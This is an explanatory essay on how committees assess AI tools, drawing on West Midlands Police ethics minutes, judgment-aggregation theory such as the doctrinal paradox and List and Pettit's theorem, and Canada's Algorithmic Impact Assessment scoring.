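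The Lab removed the data on searches without a positive find. Another police interviewee said that this reduced the risk of discrimination and left the model no less accurate or effective, but gave no figures. If so, the data failed the necessity step, and the committee never had to weigh accuracy against fairness. This type of rights objection is the easiest to settle because meeting it doesn't make the model perform worse.

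The committee also asked whether the model's remaining characteristics could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly. The Lab ran a statistical test, and an interviewee reported that the characteristics couldn't predict ethnicity. The concern was about rights, and the Lab could answer it with a technical finding.

### What the offender model's figures mean

The predictive part of the tool did less well in use than in its first tests. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 gave an accuracy of 0.92, a sensitivity of 0.75, a specificity of 0.93 and a precision of 0.38. These figures also imply how many people went on to serious harm. Call that share *p*. The tool rightly flags 75% of these people and wrongly flags 7% of everyone else, so its precision is:

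0.75*p* ÷ (0.75*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*)) = 0.38

Solving this gives *p* = 0.054, or about 54 people in every 1,000:

| | Go on to serious harm | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The tool flags about 107 people and is wrong about 66 of them. It is 92% accurate, while a tool that flagged nobody would be about 95% accurate. The flags are still informative, since a flagged person is about seven times as likely as the average person in the group to go on to serious harm.

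Oswald and colleagues suggest that if precision stays this low, the force should perhaps use the model only to identify people who are unlikely to commit serious harm. Whether the precision is acceptable depends on what the force does after flagging someone. A 38% chance that someone will commit serious harm may be a good reason to offer them drug treatment but a poor reason for the police to visit them repeatedly.

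Precision had fallen since the first tests, although the other three measures had hardly changed. This can happen when serious harm becomes rarer. If 200 people in 1,000 went on to serious harm, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 150 correct flags and 56 wrong ones, a precision of 73%. The Lab said that few people had moved into the high-harm group during part of the period, which made the model hard to assess. It rebuilt the model in 2022, and the first results were much better.

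In 2019 the committee praised the Lab for trying to avoid wrong flags. But when it received the evaluation in November 2022, the minutes recorded no comment on the fall in precision, and Oswald and colleagues found none in later minutes either. Members may have discussed it, since the minutes are not a full transcript. The researchers think the committee may not have commented because such changes are hard to interpret. Counts of people, which the committee had requested for the slavery model, would have made the fall easier to spot.

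### People suspected but not charged

The evaluation also reopened the question of whose data the model should use. The model had used data only on people charged with an offence, a choice that a Lab or police interviewee said had seemed "slightly more ethical" at the time. The evaluators recommended adding data on people the police suspected but had not charged. They argued that offender managers already used this information and that it would help the force intervene earlier. The committee was uneasy, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice* (2023) mentions a new paper from the Lab meant to answer the committee's questions.

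The minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024) record the fullest debate, held in June 2024. The Lab now wanted to use suspect data in the harm score. It presented case studies of people who would have scored higher with the extra data, and whom offender managers might therefore have noticed sooner. The Lab thought this especially relevant to domestic abuse, where a dangerous person may have few charges because victims withdrew their support for a prosecution.

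Several members objected that the tool could include someone who had never been charged. They thought this conflicted with the presumption of innocence and could worsen existing inequalities in policing. The Lab replied that it removed people once police had ruled them out, that only those with high scores would face any intervention, and that offender managers could not take punitive steps on this information alone. It added that police work always involves acting before anyone is found guilty.

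Other members supported the change. One argued that preventing harm is itself an ethical aim, and another said the force might now have a legal duty to use the data it holds. Many felt torn because they knew of reviews of serious cases in which somebody had failed to consider all the available information.

The proportionality test helps to separate these arguments. Everyone accepted the aim of preventing serious harm. But in 2019 the force had described offender management to the committee more narrowly, as supporting people who have already offended and helping them to turn their lives around (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019). That aim doesn't obviously cover someone who hasn't been charged.

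The evidence of suitability was incomplete. When a member asked how often suspect data would have led to significantly earlier identification, the Lab said this was difficult to determine because each case took so much work. A few selected cases can't show how often this would have happened. It is also unclear how much more accurate the new score would be. Suspect data would include some real offences that never led to a charge, but also some accusations against innocent people, whom the police may never rule out if the case goes unsolved.

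On necessity, the committee looked for a milder version of the tool. It asked the Lab to build in a check so that nobody could be considered for offender management on suspect data alone. The force had offered only to have the tool highlight such cases, which is weaker because a manager can ignore a warning but not a check that excludes the person.

That left the question of how to balance preventing harm against protecting people who may have done nothing wrong. The presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights formally protects people charged with an offence, so a lawyer might rely on the right to private life instead. According to Oswald and colleagues, courts have agreed that this right applies when police keep or use data on people who have not been charged or convicted, but have differed on whether the police violated it.

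Two members asked for the minutes to show that, on ethical grounds, they could not approve the project. One was Paterson-Young, a co-author of the study. The committee as a whole asked for more information, including proposals for the check, and offered to hold an extra meeting to avoid delay.

Later records show no decision. The Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* minutes for September and December 2024 don't mention the dispute. The committee held an extra meeting in January 2025, but the minutes cover only a plan for road safety cameras. In December 2025, in reply to a freedom of information request, West Midlands Police listed four machine learning models it was using to make predictions, and the offender model was not among them. The harm score is calculated from past records and is not a prediction of this type, so the list doesn't show what happened to it.

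### Alexy's weight formula

The last step of the test asks people to compare things that have no common unit. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, proposed a formula to make the comparison more explicit. Each side gets three ratings: how strongly the decision affects the principle, how important the principle is in general, and how reliable the factual assumptions are. The formula multiplies the three ratings on each side and divides one result by the other:

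(effect on A × importance of A × reliability) ÷ (effect on B × importance of B × reliability)

Effects and importance can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 for assumptions that are certain, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are merely not evidently false. Principle A takes precedence if the result is above 1, and principle B does if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the principles are tied and Alexy would leave the choice to the legislature.

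In the suspect-data dispute, let A be the protection of people who have not been charged and B the prevention of serious harm. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a member considers both principles highly important (4) and the effect on each serious (4). The tool would certainly include people without charges, so the reliability for A is 1. The Lab's claim that the data would prevent harm is only plausible, so the reliability for B is ½. The result is (4 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × ½) = 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so the force should leave the data out.

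A second member thinks the effect on uncharged people is only moderate, because most of them would never face an intervention. Their results also depend on the Lab's evidence:

| Effect on uncharged people | Evidence of benefit plausible (½) | Evidence of benefit certain (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious (4) | 2: leave the data out | 1: tie |
| Moderate (2) | 1: tie | 0.5: add the data |

Critics object that the numbers only restate a judgment someone has already made. The first member enters a 4 because they think the effect is serious, and the formula then calculates a result from that opinion. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

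Alexy answers that a logical argument doesn't supply its own premises either. The formula shows which premises a conclusion depends on, and people must then give reasons for those premises. Some ratings are easy to defend. In Alexy's example, health warnings on tobacco interfere only lightly with the manufacturers' freedom to do business and serve a serious purpose.

The critics are right that the formula can't determine which member has rated the effect correctly. But the table shows that if a larger study by the Lab produced strong evidence, both members would move one column to the right and still disagree. A committee could learn the same thing without numbers by asking each member, "If the Lab proved that this works, would you approve it?"

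### Whether "necessity and proportionality" narrows a dispute

Some of the West Midlands members doubt that the legal test helps. One told Oswald and colleagues that necessity and proportionality are "extremely difficult to define", and criticised the "ritual incantation" of these terms. Another, a self-described fan of human rights law, found the rights too broad to settle anything. People can cite the right to life both for and against the same tool.

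The minutes suggest that members rarely argue in these terms. The researchers found three references to "necessity and proportionality" in 19 sets of minutes, and the committee mentioned the right to life and the right to a fair trial once each. Some interviewees didn't mind this, because members raised the same concerns in ordinary language. A police interviewee complained that the committee concentrated on privacy and discrimination and gave less attention to how much harm a tool might prevent.

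Part of the difficulty is missing information. In July 2021 members complained that they could hardly judge a model's ethical impact without knowing how officers would use it. Lab staff told the researchers that they don't control how officers use the models. Without knowing how a tool will be used, nobody can compare it with a milder alternative or say how badly a wrong flag would affect someone, so a discussion of proportionality is bound to stay vague.

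A structured framework might help by making the force answer these questions before the meeting. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald published one in 2023 for police and security uses of automated analytics. Calder and Oswald also co-wrote the committee study, which may make them more favourable to the framework. A community representative, asked about such frameworks in general, was enthusiastic because the police would have to show their reasons. Committee members thought one could be educational, but worried about box-ticking and longer briefing papers. Oswald and colleagues say the idea needs more research.

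Completing a framework wouldn't make a decision lawful. A UK court decides whether the police violated someone's rights, not whether they considered the question properly, although it may give some weight to the balance they struck. The strongest argument for a framework is that it shows where evidence is missing. In the suspect-data case, an empty "how often?" entry under suitability would have been hard to overlook.

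### Narrowing the use instead of changing the tool

The committee has often had more success in limiting how the police use a tool. *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes several such cases. (The committee has called itself a panel since 2025, a change proposed by people who wanted to emphasise that it only advises.) The report is the panel's own account of its work and doesn't include the suspect-data dispute.

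One tool searches CCTV footage for objects, such as red cars. At the meeting in December 2024, the force described a case in which a person took seven days to review 24 hours of footage. The software processed the same footage in 26 minutes, a person reviewed the results in 35, and together they found two sightings that the first person had missed. Members asked about errors, but their main concern was that routine use could lead to a surveillance state and discourage protest. They recommended limiting the tool to serious crime and defining "serious" more clearly. The software works equally well on footage of a murder or a shoplifting, but solving a shoplifting case brings much less benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

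Another case involved no prediction. The force asked whether it should upload all indecent images to a national database, including those that children had taken of themselves or their partners. The panel supported the database but questioned treating these children as criminals, since the process meant confiscating and wiping their phones. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel Recommendations* (2025) advised separating the upload from the punishment and described wiping the phones as unnecessary. According to the annual report, the officer presenting the plan accepted a more sensitive approach.

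Members still send tools back over performance. In December 2024 the Lab presented a model that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases will commit or suffer serious harm. It had a specificity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. The committee said it was too early to judge and asked to see the model again after a proper evaluation. A year later the force listed it as one of four models in use. Neither the annual report nor the list shows whether the committee saw the evaluation first.

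### Balancing rights in advance

Limiting a tool to serious crime gives officers a rule they can apply to later cases. Ferrigno and colleagues propose handling conflicts between rights this way more generally. They distinguish case-by-case balancing, which decides only the matter at hand, from "definitional balancing", which also produces a rule for when the same answer applies in future.

The rules are defeasible, meaning they hold unless a recognised exception applies. In the main example, a public body wants to use facial recognition in public places. The starting rule is that people's privacy prevails. Public safety can override it if the system has demonstrable benefits, no less intrusive method is available, and there are safeguards such as bias audits and oversight. Evidence that the system discriminates can then defeat the exception, in which case the public body has to adjust the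 system or stop using it.

For the offender tool, the starting rule might be that the harm score uses only data on charges. An exception could allow suspect data for people who also have a charge for domestic abuse, and a further rule could cancel the exception once the police have ruled the person out. The check the committee requested is a simple rule of this kind.

Ferrigno and colleagues also suggest comparing different ways of using the same system. An AI tool that helps a university award scholarships could ask for students' consent and store little data, which would promote privacy. If it instead ranked students by income without their consent, it would promote social assistance but reduce privacy. Ranking them by academic record would promote merit but also reduce privacy. The conflict comes from how the university sets up the tool, so a team can look for a version that avoids it.

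Rules made in advance treat similar people alike, and they are harder to bend when a manager is impatient to launch. Engineers can also see from them what to build. But whoever writes the rule still has to do the balancing, so the two members who couldn't approve suspect data would probably object to the exception for domestic abuse as well. The proposal is also untested. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a conceptual framework and leave the formal model and the algorithms for later work.

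Some reviewers may not want their decisions to become rules. When the West Midlands committee discussed the CCTV tool, one member insisted on considering each use separately, so that approval for serious crime wouldn't set a precedent for lesser offences. The member had reason to worry, because the force had already expressed interest in wider use and argued that it had an ethical duty to use any advantage against all crime. A written rule could address this by limiting the approval to the listed offences and requiring a new review to add another.

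## Combining separate findings into one verdict

Once a team has its findings on performance, law and rights, it has to combine them into one verdict. The rule it uses matters little if the members agree on every finding, but can decide the outcome if they disagree. In that case, simple majority voting can lead the team to contradict itself.

### How a majority can contradict itself

Suppose the CV tool is acceptable only if it performs well enough and is lawful, leaving rights aside for the moment. Three assessors judge it as follows:

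| Assessor | Performs well enough? | Lawful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor is consistent, but two of the three think the tool performs well enough, two think it is lawful, and two would reject it. This can happen because only A is in the majority on both performance and law.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. They noticed it in cases where several judges had to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, both of which are required for liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, point out that it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and that more questions can make it worse. For example, requiring the CV tool to be justifiable to applicants adds a third question. If each of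 the three assessors thinks the tool fails a different question, all three will want to reject it, even though it passes every question by two votes to one.

Real committees produce similar patterns. In August 2023, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted on a device that treats high blood pressure by acting on nerves around the kidneys. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), members voted 13–0 that there was reasonable assurance the device was safe and 7–6 that there was reasonable assurance it was effective. They then split 6–6, with one abstention, on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and the chair broke the tie by voting no.

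This isn't strictly the doctrinal paradox, because a device can be safe and effective but do too little good to be worth the risk. The panel thought the benefit was small and was unsure how long it would last. Still, someone who heard only the final result would not know that nobody had voted against the device on safety.

The panel had voted on the manufacturer's proposed use and recommended substantial changes to the wording. In its approval letter that November, the FDA (2023) called the device an "adjunctive treatment", meaning one used alongside others.

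### Voting on the findings or on the verdict

The CV team would accept the tool if it voted separately on performance and lawfulness and derived the verdict from those results. This is called premise-based voting. Under conclusion-based voting, the team would vote only on whether to accept the tool, and would reject it. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, reports that legal scholars have found no clear-cut way to choose between the two methods.

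Premise-based voting makes the team easier to hold to account. The team can tell the decision owner that it found the tool lawful and good enough, and anyone who disagrees knows which finding to challenge. But members may have to defend a verdict that most of them oppose.

With conclusion-based voting, most members support the verdict, but the team may have no shared reason for it. If the vendor asks what to fix, B will point to the law and C will point to performance, and a majority of the team disagrees with each of them. Fixing either problem would persuade one more assessor and get the tool approved, even if the other problem is real.

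Voting on the findings can also reward dishonesty. If B expects the others to vote honestly, B can block the tool by claiming that it performs badly. The tool then fails on performance by two votes to one. C could do the same by calling the tool unlawful. Neither has a reason to lie in a vote on the verdict, because an honest vote against the tool is already the best way to stop it.

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* concludes that conclusion-based voting is less open to manipulation. Premise-based voting is safe only if members are "reason-oriented", meaning they care about the team's answer to each question. If they are "outcome-oriented" and care only about the verdict, the two methods are strategically equivalent. In the CV case, B and C would then both vote against the tool on every question, and the tool would fail under either method.

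But the lie still does damage, because the team's records would list the tool as performing badly and the vendor might spend months on a fault that only one assessor believes in. A team can spot the lie when someone's vote doesn't match the opinion they wrote before the meeting, which is another reason to collect written opinions.

### List and Pettit's theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule that avoids the paradox. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

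- It works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete. They call this universal domain.
- It counts every member equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions (anonymity).
- It treats every question in the same way. The team's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer (systematicity).
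- The team's answers are rational. It answers every question, never accepts both a claim and its opposite, and accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

The CV case shows why. The claims "the tool performs well enough", "the tool is lawful" and "the tool is not acceptable" each have the support of two of the three members. If the rule counts members equally and treats questions alike, the team has to accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the team accepts none, it must conclude that the tool is acceptable. But an acceptable tool performs well enough and is lawful, and the team has not accepted either claim. The same argument works for larger teams with an odd number of members. In teams with an even number, a tie causes the problem.

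The theorem doesn't say how often a team will contradict itself. It says that every rule must either risk a contradiction or give something up, and the rules that teams use in practice give up different things:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Consistency between the answers |
| Vote on the findings, and the verdict follows | Treating all questions alike |
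| Vote on the verdict only | A team answer on each finding |
| Consensus | A guarantee that every question gets an answer |
| Lawyers decide the legal question, or can veto | Counting members equally, and treating all questions alike |
| Gates in a fixed order | Treating all questions alike |

The list leaves out approval with conditions because adding conditions changes what the team is voting on, and the team still needs a rule for deciding the vote.

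An AI team usually loses very little by giving up equal treatment, because performance, lawfulness and acceptability are different matters and there is no obvious reason to settle them in the same way. Giving up consistency does much more harm, because a decision owner can't act on a report in which the tool passes on every point and is then rejected.

Computer scientists have also tried choosing the consistent set of answers that differs least overall from the members' answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this method to three judges who disagree in the same pattern as A, B and C. The three judges' own opinions tie, so the method doesn't produce a new compromise.

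### Majority vote and consensus

A majority vote is quick, and no single member can hold up the team. The Condorcet jury theorem is another argument for it. If voters judge independently and each has the same better than even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, and larger groups do better still.

Majority voting can work poorly for a mixed team on specialist questions, because its members aren't equally likely to be right. Suppose a lawyer has an 80% chance of answering a legal question correctly, while two engineers have a 55% chance each. If they judge independently, their majority will be right about 70% of the time, so the team would do better to ask the lawyer alone. A vote that overrules the only expert on the question is therefore a warning sign. By contrast, a majority vote among three such lawyers would be right about 90% of the time.

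Cases may also go to a vote for the wrong reasons. Under NIRS's *AI Governance Charter Template* (2023), a sample charter for company AI committees, an IT manager reviews requests for AI tools, and the committee decides by majority vote on any tool that costs more than a set amount per year. A cheap CV-screening tool could affect thousands of applicants without a committee vote.

Consensus suits a team that wants to improve a system, since members have to answer objections they could otherwise outvote. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes Z-Inspection, the method used to assess the diabetes tool in Seoul, as a structured way for experts from different backgrounds to reach agreement. But a team can agree on a broad judgment such as "trustworthy" without settling a narrower question. Z-Inspection doesn't cover lawfulness in detail, so Beuthan and colleagues had to add a discussion of the Korean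 laws that might apply.

A team that requires unanimity has no verdict while its members disagree. List and Pettit warn that such a group could end up in "a state of suspended animation". Delay favours the vendor if the tool is already in use and the tool's opponents if it isn't. A stalled team may also agree on wording that each member reads differently, such as "appropriate human involvement". The chair can check for this by asking each member separately what the company must do next.

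A team can require less than unanimity. According to a theorem that List and Pettit cite, answers to three linked questions will never contradict one another if each answer needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members, which means at least seven in a team of ten. Some questions may still get no answer if neither side reaches that threshold.

Discussion can also remove the paradox without producing full agreement. It is enough that members can be ordered from most lenient to strictest, so that on every question all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The majority's answers then match those of the member in the middle. For example, if C came to think that the tool was both unlawful and poor, the majority would find that it performs well enough but is unlawful and therefore unacceptable, which is consistent. Mixed teams may find this kind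 of ordering harder to reach, because their members tend to differ in what they worry about, not just in how cautious they are.

### Gates in a fixed order

A gate is a condition that the tool must meet regardless of its other results. If lawfulness is a gate, an unlawful tool fails however accurate it is. Gates are easy to explain, and a team that checks the cheapest ones first can avoid paying for tests of a tool it could never use.

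The order needs care. With what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sequential priority rules, a group decides questions in a fixed order and its earlier answers limit its later ones. If A, B and C follow such a rule, the order determines what the team ends up saying:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | What then follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, law, verdict | Performs well enough | Lawful | Accept |
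| Verdict, performance, law | Reject | Performs well enough | Unlawful |
| Verdict, law, performance | Reject | Lawful | Performs badly |

The members hold the same opinions whatever the order of voting, but two of the orders commit the team to a finding that most members think is false. A chair who knows how people will vote could therefore choose the result by choosing the order. The safest course is to fix the order before anyone sees the evidence and to vote on the verdict last.

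The order is easier to choose when one finding depends on another. The lawyer needs the shortlisting rates to say whether the tool discriminates, so the engineer's measurements should come first. List and Pettit note that people won't always agree on which questions have priority. A rights specialist might want to ask first whether the company should screen for career breaks at all. If the company starts with accuracy instead, it may have worked on the tool for months before anyone asks that question.

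Gates also treat a near miss like a complete failure. The CV tool's 92% clears a pass mark of 90% but would fail one of 93%. This gives people a reason to argue about the pass mark, or to test the tool in whatever way gets it through. A team should be suspicious if results are repeatedly just above the pass mark, or if somebody proposes moving it after seeing them. It helps to have different people set the thresholds and check the systems. The *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* of the General Services Administration, a US government agency, describes a governance board that sets risk thresholds and a more technical safety team that reviews proposed uses.

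If the team stops at the first failed gate, the vendor may fix one fault only to discover another at the next review. The remaining checks are worth finishing when they take little effort, even though the verdict is already clear.

### A veto for one profession

A veto lets a single member block the tool. The argument for giving the lawyer one is that outvoting the person who understands the law doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

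Lawyers with a veto have reason to be too cautious, because people may blame them for clearing a tool that a court later finds unlawful, but rarely for blocking a lawful one. The signs of too much caution are refusals that don't name a rule or say what change would solve the problem, and managers who start buying tools without telling the team. Requiring lawyers to put the rule and the change in writing makes a weak refusal easier to challenge. The veto should also cover only the legal question, so that a lawyer who thinks the tool is a waste of money has to persuade the others.

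The opposite failure is harder to notice. If everyone knows that the lawyer can stop a project, they may take the lawyer's silence as approval even when nobody has asked a legal question, so the lawyer should have to approve the project explicitly.

A veto for the rights specialist is harder to defend, because no profession has final authority over whether an effect on people is justified. A weaker power may be enough, such as the right to send the tool back until someone has answered the objection in writing. The risk is that the company writes a poor answer and carries on.

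### When deferring to experts goes wrong

A team could let each expert decide the question they know best, but it might then accept a tool that every expert would have rejected. Suppose the engineer thinks a tool performs well enough but is unlawful, while the lawyer thinks it is lawful but performs badly. The team accepts the tool because it follows the engineer on performance and the lawyer on legality.

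Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved that if a group gives two people or subgroups the final say on different but logically connected questions, no rule can always respect both their decisions and the group's unanimous opinions while staying consistent. A version of the result holds even if those people or subgroups have only a veto on their questions.

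In this example, the team should probably follow the experts, because the team's unanimous "no" rests on an engineer's opinion about law and a lawyer's opinion about engineering. But before it accepts the tool, the team should ask B and C why they disagree. B may have noticed something about how the tool works that C hasn't taken into account.

Teams need particular care when a legal answer depends on a technical fact. Suppose the lawyer clears the tool because the recruitment manager said that recruiters look through the rejected applications, but the engineer finds from the logs that they almost never do. If the team defers to the lawyer on whether the tool is lawful, it also accepts the lawyer's assumption about what recruiters do. The team can instead ask the lawyer for a conditional answer, such as "lawful if a recruiter reads each application before rejecting it, and probably unlawful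 otherwise". The engineer can then use the logs to check which condition applies. This takes more of the lawyer's time, and it works only if someone spots the factual assumption. A team can make that more likely by asking the lawyer to list the facts behind the opinion and the engineer to check the list.

Deference also fails when two experts in the same field disagree. In Dietrich and List's model, the group has to accept a subgroup's judgment on a question only when the subgroup is unanimous. If one lawyer says yes and another says no, the rule gives no answer, and letting an engineer break the tie would add little.

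If the two lawyers assumed different facts, the team can check which facts are correct. If the law is unclear, a third lawyer can help, but less than you would expect from the 90% figure. Lawyers with similar training who read the same guidance may make the same mistake.

It helps to decide in advance what happens if the experts can't agree. Withholding approval protects job applicants, but it could let a single cautious adviser block almost anything. Approving the tool makes applicants bear the uncertainty. For a tool that affects people's chances of a job, the better default is probably to withhold approval and look for a change that would satisfy both experts.

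### Approval with conditions

Such a change can turn a rejection into an approval. Suppose the company agrees that a recruiter will read every application before rejecting it, and B therefore considers the tool lawful. A and B now accept the tool on both questions, and the paradox disappears. The extra reading may reduce the time the tool saves, so the team should also check that it is still worth using.

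C still thinks the tool performs badly. If C is the engineer, the condition does not address the team's most informed objection. The team should therefore specify which finding a condition is meant to change, and the person who raised the objection should say whether the condition would be enough.

People can also agree on a condition without agreeing on what it requires. The panel on the blood pressure device discussed a post-approval study, but according to the FDA, members could not agree on which patients to compare with the treated ones. An AI team does the same when it approves a tool "subject to monitoring for bias" without choosing a measure or saying what result would end the tool's use.

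The most common failure is probably that nobody checks whether the conditions were met. Once the tool is running, the people who promised to meet them have other work, and withdrawing the tool has become expensive. The signs are conditions with no date and no named person responsible, or a deadline that has passed while the tool stays in use. Conditions that make the use lawful should be met before launch, because a promise to comply in six months means six months of unlawful rejections. Conditions to be met after launch make more sense for things the company can learn only from real use, such as whether recruiters ever overrule the tool.

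### Separate ratings first, overall judgment last

None of these rules helps much if members decide early and then interpret every finding to fit. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose the mediating assessments protocol as a way to delay that decision. Their main example is a company board considering an acquisition.

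The board first lists a few matters critical to the decision. Staff assess each one separately, using only the evidence on that matter, and rate how strongly that evidence supports or counts against the deal, regardless of how important the matter is. At the meeting, board members review each rating in turn, first individually and then as a group, and may change it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display. The board then discusses it and votes.

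The protocol combines gates with a profile. The gates are make-or-break matters that the board looks at first, and it can stop as soon as it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. The profile is a set of findings that people see side by side.

The best evidence for rating findings separately before combining them comes from job interviews. Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews, in which interviewers rate several traits separately, lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. Kahneman designed an early version for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment made after the separate ratings was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

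Much less evidence supports using the protocol in other decisions. Members of a venture capital firm described in the article said that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but these are their own impressions, and quantitative effects will take years to assess, according to the article. An army can also check its predictions against how recruits perform, but an AI team has no similar way to check its judgments about what is fair to applicants.

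The article advises against giving the ratings explicit weights, partly because executives dislike mechanical methods and partly because a formula doesn't allow for how different matters affect one another. Executives' dislike of a method doesn't make it less accurate, and the army's simple average did rather well. But that average was used to predict one outcome, a recruit's performance, whereas an AI team has to combine findings of different kinds.

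An AI team would need to adapt the protocol in two ways. Lawfulness should be a yes-or-no question instead of a rating, and a "no" should rule out the tool. The assessments also can't be completely independent when the lawyer and the rights specialist need the engineer's figures, but the engineer can give them the shortlisting rates without saying whether the tool is good enough.

The protocol doesn't remove the doctrinal paradox. A, B and C could still approve both findings and then vote to reject the tool. But they would see both findings when they voted, so the chair could ask B and C to explain the contradiction before the verdict went to the decision owner.

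## What a single risk score hides, and what it is good for

Kahneman's protocol keeps the ratings separate until the final discussion. Many organisations instead add or average their ratings into one composite score. Suppose the CV team did this with ratings out of 10 and a pass mark of 6. The engineer gives the tool's performance a 9, and the rights specialist gives its effect on applicants a 6. The lawyer thinks the tool is probably unlawful and gives it a 3. The average is 6, so the tool passes. If the vendor raised performance to a 10, the lawyer's rating could drop to 2 and the tool would still pass.

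Outsiders can rarely check how an organisation arrived at a single risk score. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an exception, because the government publishes the questions and scoring rules, and departments must publish their completed forms.

### How Canada calculates its score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current rules, last updated in May 2026. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and oversees whether departments comply. A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what it does to manage the risks. In the tool's public code, the Government of Canada attaches a weight to each scored answer, so a "yes" might add 3 points and a "no" none. The points for risk make up the raw impact score:

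| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A department can also earn up to 77 mitigation points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias testing and privacy safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

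The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, which in turn determines the safeguards required under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers 76% and above.

A project with a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which moves it down to Level II. With 61, it stays at 90 and Level III. The first 61 points therefore have no effect on the score without the sixty-second. A department with 61 points has a strong incentive to find one more, and may choose the safeguard that is easiest to add instead of the one that would help people most.

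Two very different systems can also get the same score. In this invented example, one system decides on benefits using simple data, and the other sorts sensitive records in a way that rarely affects anyone:

| Risk area | Benefits system | Records system |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 50 of 52 | 12 of 52 |
| Data | 12 of 55 | 50 of 55 |
| All other areas | 28 of 62 | 28 of 62 |
| Total | 90 of 169 | 90 of 169 |

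If their mitigation scores are also the same, both systems get the same level and the same required safeguards. But the benefits system mainly needs someone to check whether its decisions are fair and how people can challenge them, while the records system mainly needs good security.

### What a missing legal authority is worth

One of the risk questions is about the law. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must say whether the project will require "new policy or legal authority". The document doesn't give the points for each question. In the previous version of the tool, the question covered only new policy authority, and a "yes" added 2 points. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for an AI assistant that helps staff fix errors in public servants' pay, shows those 2 points,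 along with 4 for connecting to other IT systems.

It makes sense to count the need for new authority, because a project that needs it is probably doing something the department hasn't done before and deserves a closer look. The department may well get the authority before launch. As a sign of novelty, the need for it might be worth about 2 points.

But points are a poor way to express a legal judgment. If a department has no legal authority to make a decision by algorithm, an easily explained algorithm and well-protected data don't give it that authority. In a total score, though, those strengths can offset the missing authority, so a project that needs it can still score as lower risk than one that doesn't. The CV team's tool passed on its average score for the same reason.

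In Canada this probably does little harm, because the score isn't used to decide whether a project is lawful. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, whatever the impact level, partly to confirm that the programme has the authority it needs. A company that copied the questionnaire without also requiring legal consultation would have only the score.

### A hiring pilot that reached Level I

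The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used the questionnaire on its own hiring project. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a pilot with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Candidates would record spoken answers to interview questions. Software from the company Knockri would transcribe each answer and score it by how many expected work behaviours the candidate described. Human resources staff would review every candidate, and anyone could ask for an in-person assessment instead.

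The pilot had a raw score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, which fit the published results. On those figures, 37 was the lowest mitigation score that earned the deduction, which took the pilot from 33 points (26%, Level II) to 28 (22%, Level I).

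Level II would have required the Secretariat to publish an expert review or a technical description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal, post a plain-language notice, and analyse how the project affected people of different genders and other identities. Level I required none of this, although the Secretariat reported doing a gender-based analysis of the data.

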